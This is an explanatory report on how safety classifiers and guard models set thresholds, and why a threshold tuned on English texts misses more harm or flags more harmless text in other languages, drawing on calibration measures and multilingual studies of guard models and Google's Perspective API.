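# Transferring safety classifier thresholds across languages

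## What does a safety threshold promise, and what can change when the language changes?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for a harm such as toxicity, hate speech or a request for something dangerous. Social media companies run safety classifiers on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A score has no effect until the operator picks a threshold, also called the operating point. When a text's score crosses the threshold, the system blocks the text, hides it or sends it to a human moderator.

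Operators usually pick the threshold by testing the classifier on English texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. They then apply the same threshold in every language the system serves. But a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing on a Tamil message as on an English one, and the classifier may make mistakes at different rates in the two languages.

### From a message to an action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to shoplift, which is one of the examples of illicit content in OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free classifier. Many chatbots screen such requests with a guard model, a safety classifier built on a language model. The guard model's instructions call for a one-word answer, "safe" or "unsafe". Like any language model, it first computes a raw number (a logit) for every word it could produce next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration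 of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits of the two answers, *u* for "unsafe" and *s* for "safe", and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

score = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

If *u* is 2.0 and *s* is 0.6, the score is 0.80. A system with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the request, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 allows it. Suppose the user makes the same request in another language and the logits are 1.2 and 1.0. The score is then 0.55, so a system with a threshold between 0.55 and 0.80 blocks the first version and allows the second.

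Scoring a post and choosing what to do with it are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a different system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. OpenAI's guide likewise advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. The threshold is therefore part of the policy more than part of the model, and an operator can change it without retraining the model. Kayyali's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", which means raising the thresholds.

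*AI Security Literacy* (2026) reports that raising a toxicity threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 on the same set of prompts cut the share labelled toxic from 35.6% to 12.4%. The prompts came from a collection that samples equally from four bands of toxicity, so ordinary traffic would give different shares.

### Two kinds of gate

Two similar rules use thresholds but fail in different ways. A blocking gate acts against a text when the text's harm score is above the threshold. A confidence gate accepts a model's top answer when that answer's probability is above the threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) mentions both as uses of decision models, which are language models tuned to return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers.

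Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, apply a confidence threshold of 0.9 to the same harmless voice assistant request in three languages. A model identifies the user's intent. For the English "hey siri what's the time", it picks the correct intent with probability 0.98, so the request is handled automatically. It also picks the correct intent for the Swahili and Javanese versions, but with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.30, so both go to a person.

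Two quantities describe how such a gate performs. Coverage is the share of cases it handles without a person, and selective error is the error rate among those cases.

The type of gate matters when interpreting the evidence because the same drop in certainty has opposite effects. Suppose a threatening message scores 0.95 for harm in English and 0.60 in Swahili, and the threshold is 0.9. A blocking gate stops the English message but lets the Swahili one through without alerting anyone. A confidence gate sends the Swahili message to a moderator, which takes time and money but leaves the decision to someone who can read it. A confidence gate is dangerous when the model is less accurate in a language but stays confident, because the gate then accepts wrong answers.

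### Error rates, precision and prevalence

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the system flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it does not flag. Moving a given classifier's threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. When the threshold of the scam filter in *AI Security Literacy* was raised from 0.3 to 0.7, false alarms fell from 15 to 2 and missed scams rose from 18 to 36.

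Each of these rates looks at only one kind of text, so neither depends on how common harm is. Precision does. It is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and it is what a moderator experiences when working through the flagged pile. Write *p* for prevalence (the share of all texts that are harmful), *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

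At 10% prevalence, 1,000 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A classifier with a 20% miss rate and a 2% false positive rate catches 800 of them and also flags 180 of the 9,000 harmless messages. Its precision is 800 out of 980, or about 82%.

Now suppose prevalence is 2%, while the classifier, its threshold and its error rates stay the same. The system catches 160 of 200 harmful messages and flags 196 of 9,800 harmless ones, so its precision is 160 out of 356, or about 45%. The operator can still keep a promise to catch four in five harmful messages and leave 98% of harmless ones alone, but not a promise that most flagged messages are harmful.

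Real prevalence is much lower than either figure, and it does differ by language. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label random samples of tweets from a single day in September 2022. By Twitter's own policy at the time, 0.60% of French tweets were hateful, 0.19% of English ones and 0.11% of Portuguese ones. With the error rates of the worked example, precision would be about 19% in French, 7% in English and 4% in Portuguese. (English is near the bottom here, so a language can also do better than English on this count.)

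Prevalence also depends on the definition of harm. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day, put the prevalence of hate in German at 1.0%, compared with 0.25% in the later work. Most of that gap probably comes from the definition, because *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of German hate, while Twitter's policy did not list those groups as protected.

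### Calibration and discrimination

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful. In symbols, P(harmful | score = r) = r for every score r.

Calibration gives a threshold a definite meaning. If scores are calibrated, every text above a threshold of 0.8 has at least an 80% chance of being harmful, so precision above the threshold is at least 80%. For a confidence gate, calibration at a threshold of 0.9 keeps selective error at or below 10%. Calibration does not determine the miss rate or how many cases the gate will cover. Yao and colleagues point out that a model can be well calibrated in two languages without being equally confident in both. If the model is right less often in Swahili than in English, calibration requires lower confidence in Swahili, so the gate sends more Swahili cases to a person.

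The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the texts into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (texts in bin / all texts) × |observed frequency − average score|

If the average score in a bin is 0.8 and 60% of its texts are harmful, the bin contributes a gap of 20 points. Many researchers, including Liu and colleagues, compute ECE on the model's confidence in its top answer rather than on the harm score. A text with a harm score of 0.1 then counts as a "safe" answer with confidence 0.9, and the observed frequency is how often such answers are right.

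A classifier can look calibrated overall but be miscalibrated in individual languages. Suppose three quarters of the texts scored 0.8 are in English, and 90% of those are harmful, while only 50% of the texts in other languages are harmful. Overall, exactly 80% are harmful, so the classifier looks calibrated at that score. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, therefore ask for calibration by group, which requires the equation above to hold within each group separately. Here the groups are languages.

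In *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI describes the new scores as "calibrated", meaning designed to represent the probability that content violates its policies, so that a developer's thresholds should keep working when a newer model replaces the old one. That promise covers a change of model, but it does not imply that the same threshold will work in another language.

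Discrimination is how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. Its standard measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful texts caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It has a simpler reading:

AUC = P(score of a random harmful text > score of a random harmless text)

An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing.

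A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between harmful and harmless texts, or the reverse, and Petersen and colleagues give an extreme example of each. A model that gives every text the base rate is perfectly calibrated. In a language where 2% of messages are harmful, it scores every message 0.02, so its AUC is 0.5 and any threshold flags either every message or none. A model that scores every harmless text 0.49 and every harmful one 0.51 has an AUC of 1 and an ECE of 0.49. With that model, a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, but a threshold of 0.8 misses every harmful text.

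Less extreme cases occur in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on prompts disguised to get past safety systems. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harm caught, was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any adjustment that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states in a formal proposition. Recalibration, meaning the adjustment of scores or thresholds after training, can therefore correct what the scores mean, but an order-preserving adjustment cannot make a classifier better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. AUC also does not depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless texts, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes. This makes it convenient for comparing languages, but a classifier can have a high AUC even when nearly all the texts it flags are harmless.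 In the 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues, about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, which is good ranking. But at the average prevalence of 0.29%, a threshold at that point would flag 320 of every 10,000 tweets, and only about 15 of those would be hateful. The audit found no threshold in any language that gave high precision while also catching most of the hate.

### Three things that can change

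Prevalence, the position of the scores, and discrimination can all change from one language to another. The table continues the worked example, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless texts form two bell curves of equal width on a suitable scale. Real scores are messier, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. In the two middle rows, every score moves by half the standard deviation of either curve.

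| What differs from English | Miss rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prevalence 10%, AUC 0.98) | 20% | 2% | 82% |
| Prevalence is 2% | 20% | 2% | 45% |
| All scores sit lower | 37% | 0.5% | 93% |
| All scores sit higher | 9% | 6% | 63% |
| AUC is 0.85, threshold reset to keep false positives at 2% | 72% | 2% | 61% |
| AUC is 0.85, threshold reset to keep misses at 20% | 20% | 27% | 25% |

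When **prevalence** changes, the threshold no longer guarantees the same precision, though both error rates stay the same. Calibration also fails, because a score that meant an 80% probability at 10% prevalence means about 42% at 2%, unless someone corrects for the difference.

When **the position of the scores** shifts, the promised error rates no longer hold, and one rises as the other falls. If scores in a language run high, the classifier blocks more of its speakers' harmless messages, and if they run low, it lets through more of the harm aimed at those speakers. The ranking of messages is intact, so a different threshold for that language would restore the original error rates.

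Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found a large shift of this kind. They ran an open toxicity classifier on test sentences that native-speaking experts had written or validated, including harmless ones that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to reject it. The typical score of these harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.5 in both languages, the classifier flagged 42% of the harmless French sentences and 58% of the Portuguese ones. It missed 54% of the hateful French sentences that contain no slurs or insults, and 25% of the Portuguese ones. The test is deliberately hard, and the classifier ranked these sentences only slightly better than chance in either language, so a new threshold would reduce one type of error by increasing the other, and the classifier would still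 perform poorly in both languages.

A drop in **discrimination** is the most serious change, because an operator can then keep the old false positive rate or the old miss rate but not both. The last two rows of the table show the result of each choice. In the same experiments, PolyGuard, a guard model trained on seventeen languages including Hindi, had an AUC of 0.87 in English and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged about the same share of harmless sentences in both, 61% in English and 57% in Hindi, but it missed 0.7% of the hateful sentences in English and 40% in Hindi. PolyGuard was built to screen chatbot requests, not to moderate hate speech, so its absolute error rates are probably higher here than in its intended use, but this mismatch applied equally in English.

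The pattern of errors suggests the cause. If false positives rise and misses fall, or the reverse, the scores have probably shifted. If one error rate rises sharply and the other barely falls, as with PolyGuard in Hindi, the ranking has probably become less accurate. But all three changes can happen at once, and precision alone cannot distinguish them.

### Why the threshold comes from English

Tuning a threshold requires human-labelled texts, including enough harmful ones to count how many the classifier misses, and most of these texts are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Paul Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. The imbalance is milder for hate speech. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) compared eight widely used languages and found that English had 39% of the datasets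 and 41% of the labelled texts.

Datasets that nominally cover a language may also be of little use. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 25 single-language portions of safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, checking who had labelled the texts, how far the labellers agreed and whether outsiders could get the data. Claims of multilingual coverage routinely did not hold up when the auditors examined each language separately.

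Making new labels is slow because harm is rare. For their 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues took a random sample of 30,000 Portuguese tweets and had three native speakers label each one. Those 90,000 judgements found 32 hateful tweets. If a classifier missed about a fifth of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 37%. Researchers can collect harmful examples faster by searching for them, but a searched sample doesn't show how common harm is.

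Automated enforcement is expanding to more languages. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that accuracy improved across forty languages, but gives one performance figure per category of harm and none per language. A developer with Tamil-speaking users cannot work out a Tamil threshold from those figures, so they have to either label Tamil messages or use the English threshold.

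## Does a threshold fitted on English hold in other languages?

A threshold fitted on English mostly does not hold in other languages. Four research teams tested this in late 2026, and in each study a gate that worked in English accepted more wrong answers in other languages, handled fewer cases automatically, or both. However, most of their tasks were not safety tasks. The models mainly had to recognise what a user wants from a voice assistant, answer exam questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. The studies also used confidence gates, which send uncertain cases to a person. The results therefore show how a model's probabilities change with the language, but they do not directly show how that change affects a blocking gate.

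### How the experiments work

All four teams tested decision models on the same questions in English and other languages. In the basic experiment, the researchers find the threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers are correct. They apply this threshold unchanged to the other languages, then count how many answers are accepted and how many of those are wrong. Because the questions are the same, any difference between languages can't be due to harder content, though it could be due to the translation.

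Du and colleagues tested the most models, running 25 of the 27 highest-ranked open-weight models from a public leaderboard on 25,626 parallel items in 14 languages. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) fitted their thresholds on English for the same target of a 5% error rate and applied them in eleven other languages, using two tasks. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MASSIVE, it reads a request to a voice assistant and picks the user's intent from a list of 60.

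Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, also used MASSIVE, but with five intents to choose from. They fitted a threshold for the commercial model Jev on US English and applied it in 51 other locales (languages or regional varieties). Yao and colleagues mostly used a fixed threshold of 0.9, rather than choosing one to meet a target error rate. They tested three commercial services, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, and sent each one 1,000 MASSIVE requests in each of 51 languages. They wrote their analysis plan before sending any requests.

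### Wrong answers above the threshold

In Du and colleagues' experiment, the English threshold accepted too many wrong answers in all 13 other languages. The first two columns of numbers below cover all answers, and the last covers only those the gate accepted. All are averages over the 25 models.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy of accepted answers |
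|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 95.0% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%, even though the gate accepted fewer answers than in English. Confidence fell in every language, but on average only about half as much as accuracy.

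The models were only slightly overconfident in English, where their average confidence was 0.4 points above their accuracy, but the excess grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. The result also held when the researchers fitted the threshold on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, so it does not come from fitting and testing on the same English items. In that test, accepted answers were 94.9% accurate in English and 92.5% elsewhere.

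The Tamil average combines two very different groups of models. Eight models built on the same base model lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. An operator's results in Tamil could therefore be much better or much worse than the 90% figure.

Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 on the same items in Tamil. A stricter Tamil threshold can bring the error rate back down, but only by sending many more cases to a person.

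Šuppa and Kopčan found that the problem also occurs in languages with plenty of text on the web. On XNLI, the 5% threshold let through 7.8% to 12.4% errors in German and French, depending on the model, compared with 2.3% to 5.1% in English for the same six models. When they repeated the test on held-out items, the figures were 8.4% to 13.2% in German and French and 1.3% to 3.6% in English.

The same method gave a different result on MASSIVE. The table below shows four of the models. Each cell gives the error rate among accepted answers, with coverage in brackets.

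| Task and model | English | German, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese | Hindi, Swahili, Thai, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Jev | 3.5% (63%) | 9.8% (55%) | 9.9% (37%) |
| XNLI, Perplexity's pplx-decider | 4.5% (93%) | 10.4% (89%) | 13.3% (82%) |
| XNLI, Microsoft's Decision-1 | 2.3% (70%) | 11.0% (64%) | 17.4% (41%) |
| XNLI, Kev-4B | 5.1% (78%) | 12.6% (72%) | 22.4% (52%) |
| MASSIVE, Jev | 3.0% (47%) | 2.9% (39%) | 2.2% (29%) |
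| MASSIVE, pplx-decider | 1.7% (59%) | 1.9% (54%) | 2.3% (43%) |
| MASSIVE, Decision-1 | 3.7% (81%) | 4.5% (78%) | 5.2% (62%) |
| MASSIVE, Kev-4B | 6.6% (49%) | 8.0% (43%) | 11.3% (23%) |

On XNLI, errors rose sharply and coverage fell. On MASSIVE, errors mostly stayed near the 5% target, though Kev-4B's error rate in Swahili was 9.9 points above it. The main loss on MASSIVE was in coverage. Jev accepted 46.8% of the English requests but only 10.8% of the Swahili ones.

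Yao and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a smaller side experiment with OpenAI's service. With a threshold fitted for 5% errors on English, the error rate exceeded the target in 12 of 51 languages on MASSIVE and in all 15 on XNLI. The MASSIVE count is uncertain because each language had only 67 test items, and with 45 accepted answers, three mistakes are enough to exceed 5%. On XNLI, English itself had a 9% error rate, so part of the failure comes from fitting a threshold on only 156 items. The other 14 languages ranged from 11% in Bulgarian to 29% in Turkish.

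It is unclear why the two tasks differ. With 60 intents to choose from, an uncertain model can spread its probability widely, which may keep wrong answers below the threshold more often than when there are only three options. The test sets also differ in how people translated them, and Šuppa and Kopčan note that their comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the translation.

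They also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers large enough to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. They fitted the sets on English with a target rate of 90%. On XNLI, the six models' sets contained the correct answer 90% to 92% of the time in English. That rate averaged 80% to 83% across German, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, and 65% to 76% across Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. (Statisticians also call this rate "coverage", but it is different from the coverage of a gate.) Conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for fitting, and a change of language breaks that assumption.

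### A fitted threshold can fail even when scores are calibrated

Overconfidence explains part of these failures, but a fitted threshold can also fail without it. The 95% target applies to the average over accepted answers, so a gate can accept many answers with confidence well below 0.95 if enough others have confidence near 1. For example, Yao and colleagues fitted an English threshold of only 0.74 on MASSIVE.

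Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in two languages, and the threshold is 0.8. Among its accepted English answers, 80% have a confidence of 0.98 and 20% have a confidence of 0.83. Their accuracy is

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.95

In the other language, the model is sure less often, and only half of the accepted answers have the higher confidence:

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.905

The error rate nearly doubles, from 5% in English to 9.5% in the second language, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated in both, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

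Jev's results fit this explanation. Brom and Weigang fitted a threshold on English so that 95% of accepted answers would be correct, but Jev met that target in only 8 of the 51 other locales. Yet its expected calibration error stayed between 0.9% and 3.0% in every locale, compared with 1.6% in English. Without a threshold, Jev answered 96.1% of the English test items correctly, so the English threshold probably accepts nearly every answer. Accuracy can then drop by only about one point before it misses the target. Jev met the target only where its accuracy fell by less than about one point. The drops ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 points and were largest in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh.

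The guarantee held in 8 of 51 locales, but this count doesn't show how badly it failed in the others. The researchers drew 2,000 random calibration samples from their English data and fitted a threshold on each. They counted the guarantee as holding in a locale only if they were confident that it would fail for at most 5% of such samples. A locale fails this test whether its accepted answers are reliably 94% accurate or only 87% accurate.

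If an operator instead takes the threshold directly from the probability scale, calibration caps selective error in every language. At a threshold of 0.9, the cap is 10%. In the main experiment by Yao and colleagues, which used 0.9, the highest error rate in any language was 8.2%. The number of answers that reached 0.9 varied by language.

### Right answers below the threshold

With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the gate automatically handled 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Microsoft's and Perplexity's models were more confident overall but showed the same pattern. With all three models, the gate automatically handled a smaller share of requests in each of the 50 other languages than in English. The difference was statistically detectable in 44 to 47 of those languages, depending on the model, after correction for the 50 comparisons.

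Some of this loss is reasonable, since the models also make more mistakes in most of these languages. To exclude the effect of those mistakes, Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a model answered correctly in both English and the other language. The English version still cleared the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 points for Perplexity's model, 11.2 for OpenAI's and 11.7 for Microsoft's. The gap varied widely by language. For OpenAI's model it was 2 points in Japanese and 37 in Javanese, and for Microsoft's it reached 39 in Tamil.

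The cost is work for people that the model had already done correctly. The share of all requests that are correct but deferred follows from three familiar quantities:

correct but deferred = accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective error)

For OpenAI's model in Swahili, accuracy was 66%, coverage 36% and selective error 5.8%. The threshold therefore rejected correct predictions on about 32% of all requests (66 − 36 × 0.942), compared with 22% in English.

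MASSIVE's requests were originally written in English, so the versions in other languages may be less natural. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers used requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written and people had translated into English. The English versions still cleared the threshold more often, by 25.0 to 33.4 points. The question and answer options were in English throughout, which could also have favored English requests. When the researchers had them translated into each user's language, the gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points on OpenAI's model and did not change detectably on the other two.

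Coverage can be much lower in other languages than in English even when ECE shows no detectable difference. For OpenAI's model, each language's ECE was within 1.8 points of the English figure, and no difference was statistically detectable, but coverage was up to 32 points lower than in English. For Microsoft's model, ECE was detectably worse than in English in one language, while coverage was detectably lower in 44. For Perplexity's model, ECE was detectably worse in 6 languages and coverage was detectably lower in 47.

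Two languages can have the same expected calibration error (ECE) but differ in how many answers pass a threshold, because ECE doesn't measure how many answers are confident. Suppose that in English every answer has a confidence of 0.95 and 95% are right. In another language, half the answers have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.75 and are right 75% of the time. Both languages have an ECE of zero, but a threshold of 0.9 passes every answer in English and half the answers in the other language.

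A gate can also have similar coverage across languages and still accept many wrong answers. On XNLI, Yao and colleagues found that laya-multilingual, a small open model, handled between 71% and 83% of cases in every language, but up to 34% of the answers it accepted were wrong. An evaluator needs both coverage and selective error for each language, at the threshold the system uses.

### The safety items

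Only Du and colleagues included safety questions in their comparison of confidence with accuracy across languages. Four of their 19 parallel test sets concern safety: three contain harmful requests to a chatbot and one contains toxic text. Averaged over these four sets, accuracy fell by 4.3 points outside English, while confidence fell by only 1.3. In Swahili, overconfidence on safety questions grew by 11.6 points, the largest increase they report for any kind of task in any language. Accuracy on the toxic text set fell by 37 points in Swahili and by 20 in Thai.

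The toxicity figures should be read with caution because the models' accuracy on this test set was only 56.6% even in English. A 37-point drop from there leaves about 20%, which is what random guessing would score on a five-level scale. A model that reads some Swahili should do better, so the test itself may be part of the problem.

Šuppa and Kopčan, who used the same data (RTP-LX), give two reasons why the data may account for part of these drops. First, three annotators from each country or region labelled the texts by their own standards, and their toxicity rating differed from the English one for 54% of the matched texts. A model that applied the English annotators' standards equally well in every language would therefore still appear to get worse outside English. Second, Swahili is one of two languages whose texts they found do not line up with the English ones, and they left it out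 of their main comparison. The 37-point drop may therefore be measured on different texts. The 11.6-point figure includes the toxicity items, so it has the same problem. The Thai texts do line up, but different labelling standards could still account for some of the 20 points.

The results on harmful requests are more convincing because the models handled these requests well in English. On PolyGuardPrompts, which covers the most languages of these sets, accuracy was 90.8% in English and on average 4.7 points lower in other languages, while confidence was 1.5 points lower. On MultiJail, which covers five of the other languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.5. On SEA-SafeguardBench, which also covers five, confidence fell almost as much as accuracy, by 1.0 points compared with 1.1. All the non-English items in PolyGuardPrompts are machine translations, which may be easier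 or harder than what users write.

These results suggest that safety questions behave more like XNLI than like MASSIVE. On XNLI, which tests inference, and on the safety tasks, confidence fell less than 40% as much as accuracy. On MASSIVE, which tests intent recognition, it fell 56% as much. Du and colleagues also found that accuracy in identifying a text's topic hardly changed across languages, while judgements about what a text implies suffered most. Deciding whether a message is a threat or a joke is closer to judging what it implies. If the resemblance to XNLI holds, a safety gate with an English threshold is likely to make more confident mistakes in other languages, as well as return more low-confidence scores. However, the evidence for this resemblance comes from only four test sets, and one of them is doubtful.

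### What this means for a blocking gate

When the question is "Is this text harmful?", a very low harm score is a confident "no". A confidence gate at 0.9 therefore refers a text to a person only when its harm score is between 0.1 and 0.9, a range in which a blocking gate at 0.9 does nothing.

The table shows what happens when a text's harm score changes with the language. The last column is for a stricter system that blocks at 0.3, as a service for children might.

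| Text and change in harm score | Confidence gate at 0.9 | Blocking gate at 0.9 | Blocking gate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 0.95 → 0.60 | Sends it to a person | Lets it through | Still blocks it |
| Harmless, 0.05 → 0.40 | Sends it to a person | Still lets it through | Blocks it |
| Harmful, 0.95 → 0.05 | Accepts "harmless" | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Harmless, 0.05 → 0.95 | Accepts "harmful" | Blocks it | Blocks it |

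In the top two rows, the model still gives the right answer a probability above 0.5, but a lower one than in English, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. A blocking gate with a high threshold then misses more harm but doesn't flag more harmless texts. With a threshold below 0.5, the gate flags more harmless texts but doesn't miss more harm. At exactly 0.5 nothing changes, because the same answer is still the more probable one.

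If the gap of 8.6 to 11.7 points carried over to harmful messages, a blocking threshold of 0.9 would miss roughly 90 to 120 more of every 1,000 that the model recognises in both languages. This is only an illustration, because the gap was measured on a task with 59 possible answers, where a model can lose confidence by dividing its probability among many similar intents. A classifier that chooses between "harmful" and "harmless" can't do this, since any probability one answer loses goes to the other.

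A lower threshold for that language would catch the harmful texts that now score 0.60. It would also flag any harmless texts that now score as high, so how much it helps depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap.

In the bottom two rows, the model is confidently wrong, as it was more often on XNLI outside English. If it confidently calls harmful texts harmless, a blocking gate misses them, and no reasonable threshold will help, because a threshold low enough to catch a score of 0.05 would also block most ordinary messages. If it confidently calls harmless texts harmful, the gate blocks messages from people who did nothing wrong, and even a very high threshold may not prevent this.

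Selective error counts missed threats and harmless messages flagged as threats together. If the error rate among accepted answers rises from 5% to 10%, the increase could come entirely from either kind of mistake. The 4.3-point drop in accuracy on safety items is ambiguous in the same way. It is a reason to expect a blocking gate to perform worse in other languages, but it doesn't show whether the gate will block too much or too little.

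A low selective error also guarantees little when harm is rare. If 1% of messages are harmful and a model confidently calls every message harmless, 99% of its accepted answers are right, which meets a 95% target even though the gate catches no harmful messages. An operator who wants to know whether a blocking gate works in Tamil therefore has to measure its miss rate on harmful Tamil messages and its false positive rate on harmless ones, rather than rely on a confidence gate's accuracy.

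Operators often choose a blocking threshold to reach a certain precision in English, so that, say, 95% of the blocked texts are harmful. If scores are calibrated, precision equals the average score of the blocked texts. In a language where fewer harmful texts score near 1, that average is closer to the threshold, so precision is lower. A threshold of 0.8 that gives 95% precision in English could therefore give as little as 80% in another language, even if scores are perfectly calibrated in both.

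## How unevenly do toxicity classifiers and guard models treat different languages?

Toxicity classifiers and guard models treat languages very unevenly, flagging too much in some and too little in others. Google's Perspective API gave German texts higher toxicity scores than English translations of the same texts, so using one threshold for both languages would have removed many more German posts. Recent guard models, however, miss far more hate in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters than in English.

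### Perspective API and German

Perspective API is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) puts its peak use at 500 million requests a day and calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research.

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) ran Perspective API on about 2.7 million randomly sampled tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries.

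To check whether German speakers were simply ruder, the researchers machine-translated 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The median toxicity score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Machine translation can soften insults, so they also tested Italian. In samples of 10,000 tweets, the German originals scored higher than their English translations by a median of 0.085, while the Italian originals scored about the same as their English translations. Translating Italian tweets into both German and English gave similar results.

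A shift of 0.085 had a large effect at a high threshold. At 0.7, the threshold Jigsaw recommended, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across all the thresholds tested, the median increase was about 430%. The score gap was much wider among tweets with high German scores, the only ones a high threshold affects. (This is partly because most of the English translations scored near zero, so a tweet with a high German score was almost bound to show a wide gap.) Subtracting 0.085 from every German score would therefore not have made the threshold work as it did in English.

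German summaries also scored higher across 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both languages, although nearly all the scores were low. Ten values made up more than a tenth of all the German tweet scores, which suggests a fault in the model. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the repeated values.

The study had no human labels, so it can't give a false positive rate or show how well Perspective ranked German texts. If the ranking was good, a higher threshold for German would have solved most of the problem.

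Perspective's scores could also be too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A platform with a threshold of 0.7 would have blocked only the English version, though a single word is weak evidence of a general pattern.

Even in English, a score of 0.7 didn't mean a 70% chance of toxicity in real traffic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on that mix, so that a text scored 0.7 had odds of 7 to 3 of being toxic. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the odds shrink by a factor of 99:

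(7/3) × (1/99) ≈ 0.024

That is a probability of about 2%. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. When other researchers rescored a collection of English prompts with a later version, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic. Retraining could therefore make a threshold fitted on English stop working even in English. Nogara and colleagues collected their scores in 2022 and 2023, so later versions may have scored German differently.

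Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the German test on new texts. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use as a fixed baseline. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

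### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues used labelled sentences, so they could measure both false positives and missed hate. For each of eleven languages, they took 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate and 138 to 145 hateful sentences that contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. They tested five open systems: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5, and three guard models (PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard). To save time, they ran the guard models on a sample of the harmless sentences in nine of the languages.

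In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmless sentences flagged and the second is the percentage of hateful sentences missed.

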